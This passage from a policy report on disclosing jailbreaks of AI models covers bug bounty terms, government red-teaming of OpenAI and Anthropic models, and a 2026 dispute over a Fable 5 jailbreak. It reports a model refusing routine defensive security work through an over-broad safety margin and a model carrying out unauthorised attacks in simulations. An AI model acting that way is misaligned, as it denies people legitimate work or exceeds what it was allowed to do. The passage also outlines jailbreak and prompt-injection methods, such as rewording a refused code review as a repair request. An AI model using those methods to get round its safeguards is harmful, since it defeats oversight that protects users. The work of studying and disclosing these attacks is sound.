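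OpenAI's programmes are narrower, and it has published more about how they work. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. Those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement and join a private platform. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers had to write one prompt that would get the model, from a new chat, to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for an attempt that got four answers.

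| Programme | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | A set number of harmful questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 |
| OpenAI (2025), GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt, five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6, July 2026 | One universal jailbreak of a preset biology test | $50,000 |

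The July change also made OpenAI's programme permanent, with applications open at all times. This partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that bounties open for only a month or two and target very specific products. The programme is still limited to biology, and OpenAI still chooses who may take part.

The April terms promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. Someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later might have received nothing but would still have been bound by the agreement.

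Even $50,000 is well below OpenAI's top reward for a conventional flaw. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that an exceptional critical finding can now earn more than three times as much. Mozilla's programme pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights, the numerical values that make up the model, according to 0DIN's *Program Scope*. Contests also reward jailbreaks, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described one with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

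The company that pays also decides whether a jailbreak succeeded and how serious it was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that it grades against criteria outsiders can't see, and that it has a reason to be strict, since developers like to advertise how well their models held up. Even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that developers dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetable for fixes. Keeping the questions secret is defensible, because a list of dangerous biology questions might help someone who wants to do harm, and a developer could train its model to refuse only those questions. Anthropic also promised its participants detailed instructions and feedback. But neither point is a reason to prevent an independent biologist from checking the grading under the same secrecy.

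### Silence after the fix

The embargo in ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure eventually ends, but in the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties it may never end. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The company may well fix a problem that is reported to it privately, but the public report that would normally follow requires the company's permission.

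There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete, and someone who reads the original prompt can more easily find a variant that still works. The same prompt may also work on a rival's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can update. The answers a biology jailbreak produces may be dangerous in themselves, and a usable weapon recipe remains unsafe to publish however the company changes its classifier.

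Secrecy also makes early testing possible, which lets a company fix jailbreaks before they expose the public. Anthropic gave participants access to unreleased classifiers, and few companies would do that if testers could publish everything immediately.

But these arguments are strongest for withholding the harmful answers and nearly as strong for withholding the full prompt. They are weak for withholding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak on a certain date and that the company took, say, 40 days to stop it. Publishing those facts would give an attacker almost nothing to copy, yet both companies' terms cover them.

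The loss matters because outsiders then cannot check a fix. When OpenAI said it had mitigated Time Bandit, journalists tried the jailbreak and found that it still worked. If Kuszmar had reported it under the terms of these bounties, he could not have shown it to the journalists. He could have gone back to OpenAI, but without a deadline or the right to publish if the company disagreed. In software, the prospect of publication seems to make vendors patch faster. A company running a private bounty may still move quickly out of concern for safety or its reputation, but finders have given up their main way of putting pressure on it.

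Anthropic publishes some results itself. It reported that 183 people took part in an early test of its classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues later counted the serious jailbreaks that testers found in several versions. These figures are useful and show that a company can discuss its failures without publishing prompts. But the company chose which figures to release, and the agreements prevent participants from saying whether anything is missing.

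Non-disclosure also makes it harder to warn other companies. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services with nearly the same wording, so a jailbreak found on one service may also work on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the agreements don't clearly permit participants to tell anyone but the company they reported to. Anthropic promises in its general security bounty never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. That is the right rule, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks.

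A company that receives a jailbreak report could warn other developers. In an early policy statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic said that developers needed a way to disclose serious risks and remedies to each other, and that it was testing one with other laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company could use it to send a jailbreak report to a rival within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since a finder who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't tell whether anyone else has heard about the jailbreak.

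The terms may also put off some of the people the companies most want to hear from. Householder and colleagues gave that warning about software, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report similar complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter said the subject was well within their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away. Testers who stay away may drop the matter or post the jailbreak on social media, where it reaches attackers before the developer has had time to fix it.

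Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Participants would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work "at a high level" once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This is a sensible compromise, but "high level" needs a definition. CERT/CC did not publish a full prompt for Time Bandit, but its description was enough for a reader to try the jailbreak. A safer rule would let the finder publish the date, the model, the severity, the time to a fix and the general class of technique, and require a separate decision before anything more specific was published.

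### Legal protection for testers

A researcher looking for a jailbreak has to ask a model for things its developer forbids. This usually breaks the terms of service and looks just like misuse. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either when someone tests in good faith and follows certain rules.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies for two promises. The first was a legal promise not to sue people whose research followed accepted disclosure practices. The second, which they called a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers from account suspension. Companies can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies such as universities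 could vet applicants, and that people who lost their accounts should have a proper way to appeal.

Written promises of legal protection have become fairly common. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of those that didn't. Companies with longer, more developed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to include such a clause, so the gap doesn't show that concern about AI research led them to add it. A clause may also cover only the research that the policy invites, so testers may not be protected if jailbreaks are out of scope.

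Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty rules leave it unclear whether people who report jailbreaks are protected from legal action. The company says it will take no legal action over good-faith efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy". The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but asks people to email them in, so a court or a cautious lawyer could conclude either that the promise covers these reports or that it doesn't. Anthropic also keeps "final and sole discretion" over who counts as acting in good faith, and the promise does not mention account bans.

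Anthropic requires testers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, a condition that fits jailbreaks especially badly. For a login bug, opening one test account may be enough. To prove that a jailbreak is universal, a tester has to get harmful answers to many different questions, and each answer takes them further into conduct that the usage rules prohibit. OpenAI's April bounty required five such answers for full payment.

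HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, records whether each programme has adopted a safe harbour specifically for AI research. That entry is blank for the May rules. The entry for HackerOne's general safe harbour is also blank, even though Anthropic's own text contains a legal promise, so the blanks may mean only that nobody filled them in.

People accepted into a private bounty face much less legal risk, because the company has vetted them and asked them to attack its model, but they must also accept a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who wants to stay free to publish, or to warn a second developer, has to work outside the bounty and rely on a general safe harbour that may not cover jailbreaks. Householder and colleagues cited a survey in which the threat of legal action made many software researchers wary of working with vendors, even though those researchers were mostly looking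 for flaws that vendors agreed were flaws.

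## Government testers who report privately and publish outlines

Two government bodies can look for jailbreaks without the legal risk that outside researchers face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, test companies' models under voluntary agreements, often before release. They report what they find privately to the company, which changes its safeguards, and they later publish an outline without the prompts. No other arrangement for jailbreaks has followed the sequence of fixing before publishing so smoothly, but OpenAI has released two models without independent confirmation that its fixes worked.

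### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI's best-known case involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access and later tested the released product. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

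CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The repair was very fast, but the attack was not a jailbreak. Its victim would have been the user, and CAISI started from two conventional software flaws that engineers could correct in code. The attack needed every part to work, so OpenAI could stop it without making the agent immune to hijacking. Hijacking was still possible a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, scores the flagship version 0.91 out of 1 for resisting hostile instructions hidden in search results and similar material.

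### Jailbreaks and misconfigurations in 2025

AISI's work with OpenAI that year did involve jailbreaks. From May 2025 its team attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The team could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI switched off account bans during the tests.

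The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the system, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which covered two kinds of weakness. Some were universal jailbreaks that got past the monitors, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve the monitors. Others were configuration mistakes, close to ordinary bugs, that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

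OpenAI did not say how many reports were of each kind or how long the fixes took, so readers cannot compare its speed with CAISI's one business day.

OpenAI reported that AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This is some of the better evidence that repeated private reports can make new jailbreaks harder to find, as well as stopping the old ones. But it is a judgement without figures, published by the company that built the safeguards. The next day, in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomed the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published and referred readers to them for details. NIST did the same on CAISI's behalf.

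### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the later one. By the time the report was published, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

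The 10-minute jailbreak was already public, so the expert only had to find and apply it, and the developer could have learned of it without a private report. The later system required a new jailbreak. Some of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from blocking known jailbreaks, which the classifier experiments suggest is easier than blocking new ones.

Two systems are also too few to show that the whole industry improved. Xander Davies of UK AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. AISI also saw much less progress outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributed the variation mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

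The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is a useful measure to publish, because it indicates how strong a safeguard is and gives an attacker nothing to copy. But it depends on who the testers are and what they can see. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The figure also covers only the first discovery, since someone else can use a leaked jailbreak in minutes even if it took seven hours to find.

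### Universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's 2026 models

In the system card for GPT-5.5, dated 23 April 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against computer attacks. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to find and worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model even though AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

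According to the same card, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI thought the model might therefore be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the attack was probably easier than a real one.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. Some of these let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, and the model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive skill. In Anthropic's research, by contrast, two jailbreaks that disguised the conversation made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions.

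When OpenAI published the card on 9 July, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones, but the general release went ahead. OpenAI had started with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, so the government had some influence over the timing.

| Model | System card, 2026 | Jailbreaks AISI reported | State of the fix | Released? |
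|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | One universal jailbreak, found in six hours | AISI could not verify the final safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI worked on those reported; AISI expected similar ones | Yes |

OpenAI published a measurement of one fix, for a jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to 0% after further changes. OpenAI can apparently stop a known jailbreak completely, but it gave no figure for similar attacks, which were the subject of AISI's warning.

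OpenAI justifies releasing the model by arguing that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that a developer can realistically only make them hard to find. It adds that a serious computer attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon give up. This is a fair reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, but the ones AISI found lasted through long tasks. Against those, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and account bans to stop the attacker in time.

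OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at its highest level of cyber capability, so a jailbreak of it could do more damage than one of GPT-5.6. In the section on safeguards, OpenAI describes jailbreak tests by four private organisations and none by a government. The four found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and how much of the model's skill survived. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

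On 28 September, UK AISI published a finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It is not publicly known whether AISI also tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks or, if it did, what it found.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised to check that everything found in earlier testing was still covered. The Astra card says that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Software engineers similarly retest old bugs after changing a program. This is a sensible way to make sure fixes keep working, though OpenAI was assessing its own work. Astra also refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts on cyber topics, up from 59% for the flagship version of GPT-5.6. That comparison slightly overstates Astra's improvement because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to beat the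 earlier models.

### Publishing existence without method

OpenAI described the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in four sentences, without explaining how to carry it out. Readers learn that the jailbreak was universal, worked on every request in the test, and took an expert six hours to find, and that nobody outside the company had confirmed the fix.

CERT/CC did nearly the reverse with Time Bandit, describing the method without reporting any test of the fix. OpenAI's short account is safer and more useful to most readers. A business that had built a product on GPT-5.5 could have read it and added its own checks. An attacker would have learned that a few hours of expert searching might succeed, which is some encouragement but little help with the search itself.

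OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before anyone outside the company had confirmed a fix, and it disclosed the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks while AISI still expected to find more like them. A jailbreak's existence can therefore be made public before its method, as with software flaws in Project Zero's early notices. The method may have to stay secret for years if variants keep working.

These disclosures also weaken the case for requiring participants in OpenAI's private bounties to keep every finding secret. OpenAI has itself told the public about universal jailbreaks in two of its leading models, so it evidently considers that much safe to disclose. It could let participants disclose the same amount about their own findings.

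The outlines could include more without revealing the method. OpenAI said how long a fix took only in the ChatGPT Agent case. Publishing dates and success rates for close variants would help readers judge whether the private reports reduced misuse, which they can't do now. Naming the general class of technique would also help rival developers. In September 2025, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out principles for disclosing safeguard weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI went well beyond an outline by introducing an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks.

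### What the arrangement depends on

Companies take part voluntarily and can decline to give access. AISI has announced work on safeguards or safety with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and CAISI tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Government testers don't need permission to download open-weight models, and AISI has measured the hacking skill of several, but a private report about an open-weight model can't lead to a full fix.

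The work is also fast because few people do it. AISI's experts could see why a monitor had blocked a prompt, ask for a special test version and talk to OpenAI's engineers every week. Kuszmar, who found Time Bandit, could not get anyone at the company to answer him. Giving every finder AISI's level of access would be impractical, and it would be dangerous because that access includes internal rules and models without guardrails.

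Even trusted testers can lose control of models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet in this state during external cybersecurity tests, including one run by UK AISI. Those tests measured hacking skill, not resistance to jailbreaks, but both kinds of testing can require versions of a model that the public never gets. UK AISI described changes to its security on 1 October 2026.

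The developer also influences much of what the public learns. In 2025 both governments left the details to the companies, and the 2026 jailbreaks appeared in OpenAI's own system cards. None of these accounts mentions a deadline after which AISI or CAISI would publish without a working fix. CERT/CC has had such a deadline for software since 2000. A government institute that published against a company's wishes might lose its access, which gives it a reason to be tactful. But AISI's criticism of Astra in September suggests it is willing to embarrass a partner, at least over how a model behaves.

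UK AISI has been more discreet about jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the system that took seven hours to jailbreak "Model B" and doesn't name the one that took 10 minutes. Naming the weaker system after its developer had blocked that public jailbreak would have given attackers very little help, and it would have let customers know which product had been so easy to break.

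## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak report with an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release. Government officials heard about the finding at nearly the same time as Anthropic, and the two disagreed about whether it mattered.

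### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations use Anthropic's most capable models to defend their software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in computer attacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

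On a call with White House officials about another matter on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up what his researchers had found, according to two people familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and they spoke the same day. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but said that the hacking skills of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

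At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Willison was testing Fable with an automatic script and logged the cut-off at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*).

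On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Who heard first

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and put this before Jassy's call, but they give no source or date. In earlier coverage, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact, and Fortune (2026) mentioned the next day that some reports had Amazon going to Anthropic first.

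Anthropic's statement of 12 June supports that order of events. The company had already reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the directive, but said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The written report must therefore have come from someone else, most likely Amazon.

Amazon could have given Anthropic at most two days' private notice before Jassy spoke to officials on 11 June, because Fable was released on 9 June. Project Zero gives vendors seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw.

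The administration and Anthropic describe the hours before the order very differently. The administration's version comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) is based on Sacks's post on X. People close to Anthropic gave its version to Axios and others. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) includes both sides' accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act.

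| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway | The government had approved the release |
| The request on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without details of the threat |
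| The reply | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused, calling the jailbreak minor | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Even if officials did spend hours asking, Anthropic did not have time to fix the problem before the government acted. A provider can switch off a hosted model in 90 minutes, but it can't train and test a new classifier in that time. Anthropic could have paused Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If that is true, a promise to block the technique by a certain date might have been enough.

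### How serious the jailbreak was

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's report. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

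The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and a less capable Anthropic model, Opus, on open-source code with flaws that already had CVE identifiers and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to do a security review but complied when they reworded the request to ask for repairs. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to locate flaws. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

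Anthropic then tried other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers used flaws they already knew about, which made the answers easy to check, and a weak model may find an easy flaw as well as a strong model does. A better test would be whether the rewording gets Fable to find flaws that Mythos can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not describe such a test.

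Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. Defenders constantly ask models to find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and she regards that as the most valuable thing a model can do for them. But Fable had refused to review the same code when asked directly, so the rewording did get past a safeguard, though one that was stricter than it needed to be. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case, routine defensive work that it had chosen to block as a precaution.

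About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their experience with other models is relevant, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the signatures add little to her assessment of it.

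### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave legal grounds but, according to Anthropic, no specific details of the security concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carried an account by Reuters, which had seen a copy of the letter. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models. He relied on a 2018 law that lets his department control emerging technologies essential to national security.

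Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give this fear a factual basis, but the law firm found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The department had also previously held that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

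Sacks gave a more specific reason, saying that the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He argued that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass minor. An administration official added that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

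That is a partial answer to the open letter. If a technique gives access to everything a model can do, how capable the model is matters more than the few examples in a report. But neither Sacks nor the official offered evidence that this technique did so.

The White House may have had other motives. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish who the group was or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a stronger claim, that such a group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. If so, a much shorter deadline would have been reasonable. But Albergotti's updated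 article describes access to Mythos and does not mention any use of the jailbreak.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls over a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic then revoked that access. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

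Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

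A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests of the jailbreak. If those tests showed Fable doing something that weaker models couldn't, publishing that result would have strengthened the government's case without revealing how to repeat the jailbreak.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its staff met officials almost every day. According to one official, the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The heads of several agencies then approved the result one by one.

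An outside party had therefore checked the fix before the model came back, which did not happen with Time Bandit or GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That fits poorly with the official's account, although CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this gap closed.

The main change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so Anthropic must also detect people who keep trying. Anthropic published no success rate for close variants of the technique, so how often the jailbreak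 still works is only partly known.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeated Amazon's experiment after 1 July might well have got the same results from the weaker model. The new classifier makes attackers' work harder only if the rewording would have let them use Fable's greater skill on harder code, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would have.

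### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic knew before the launch that its classifiers would make mistakes, so it set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable's larger than any earlier model's.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (an obvious attack), and requests become dangerous at 60. If the developer blocks everything from 60 up, a rewording that lowers the score by 20 can get a dangerous request through, because one that would otherwise score 75 scores 55. Blocking everything from 30 up would still stop that request. The rewording would then work only for requests that would otherwise score between 30 and 49, which are harmless. However, the lower threshold would also block honest requests that score between 30 and 59.

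According to Anthropic, the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June fell inside this safety margin or slightly beyond it, where a request is ambiguous but not clearly dangerous. On that view, the margin worked, because Amazon's researchers got through part of it without reaching the abilities it protects. The new classifier restored the margin, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

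Most software patches don't have this drawback. When a vendor stops an office program from accepting an overlong picture title, hardly anyone loses anything, because no honest user wanted the program to fail. Some patches slow a program down or remove a feature, but the vendor can usually fix the fault and keep the function. With Fable, the attacker and the defender want the same output and may type the same words, so a classifier that reads only the conversation often can't tell them apart.

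Honest users also far outnumber attackers. Suppose people send a million harmless coding requests a day and attackers send 100 that use the reported technique. If the new classifier flags another 0.5% of the harmless requests, it blocks 5,000 of them to stop 99 attacks. These figures are invented because Anthropic did not say how much the false positives rose. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm, since a developer gets a weaker answer instead of none.

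Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that it had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The classifier targeted coding, so it probably doesn't explain the biology complaints. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the technique itself if Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, but right about the harm to defenders. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails". She argued that guardrails that make software flaws harder to find do not remove them.

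A software vendor can often fix a bug it considers trivial with little downside, but blocking a trivial jailbreak may make an AI product worse for thousands of people. An AI developer therefore needs to know how severe a jailbreak is before deciding whether to fix it. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon and others, and opened a new programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable.

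### Pliny's public claim

Another tester, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, had made his finding public straight away. Shortly after the launch, he announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents together to get information on computer attacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was Fable's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

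Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models. Fable's strongest protections are separate classifiers, which keep working even when the model complies. The company said that Fable had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also did a wider review of the model's recent use and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

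The claim about other models is plausible, because Fable passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8 and a screenshot may not show which model answered. But Anthropic was using a narrower definition of "jailbreak" than most people do. If Fable was meant to refuse questions about explosives and Pliny got it to answer, he had jailbroken it in the ordinary sense, even if the same information was available in any library. DeepSeek had made a similar argument about Inception.

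Outsiders could not settle the argument because they could see Pliny's screenshots but could not see the company's logs or check the review of recent use. An independent tester with access to the screenshots and the logs could have reported in a sentence or two whether the classifiers had failed.

### What the two routes achieved

Pliny's post reached Anthropic and the public at the same moment. Customers learned that someone claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards, and the company had to answer in public. Anthropic did not announce a fix and, if its analysis is right, it had nothing urgent to repair. The post did little damage if the jailbreak's answers were harmless. If the jailbreak had been dangerous, others could have started copying whatever the screenshots revealed before Anthropic could respond.

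The post may have had a larger indirect effect. CyberScoop reported that claims by both Amazon and another researcher had alarmed the administration. It did not name the researcher, who may have been Pliny. Anthropic, however, believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Amazon's report led to a fix and to independent tests of it. It is doubtful that the fix prevented any misuse, given what other models could already do. In the meantime, defenders lost access to Fable for more than two weeks. If Amazon had privately told only Anthropic, nothing might have changed, since a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was to do nothing. Doing nothing could have been the right decision. Someone who had found a software flaw and disagreed with such a decision could have published the flaw, but Amazon complained to officials who could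 order a shutdown.

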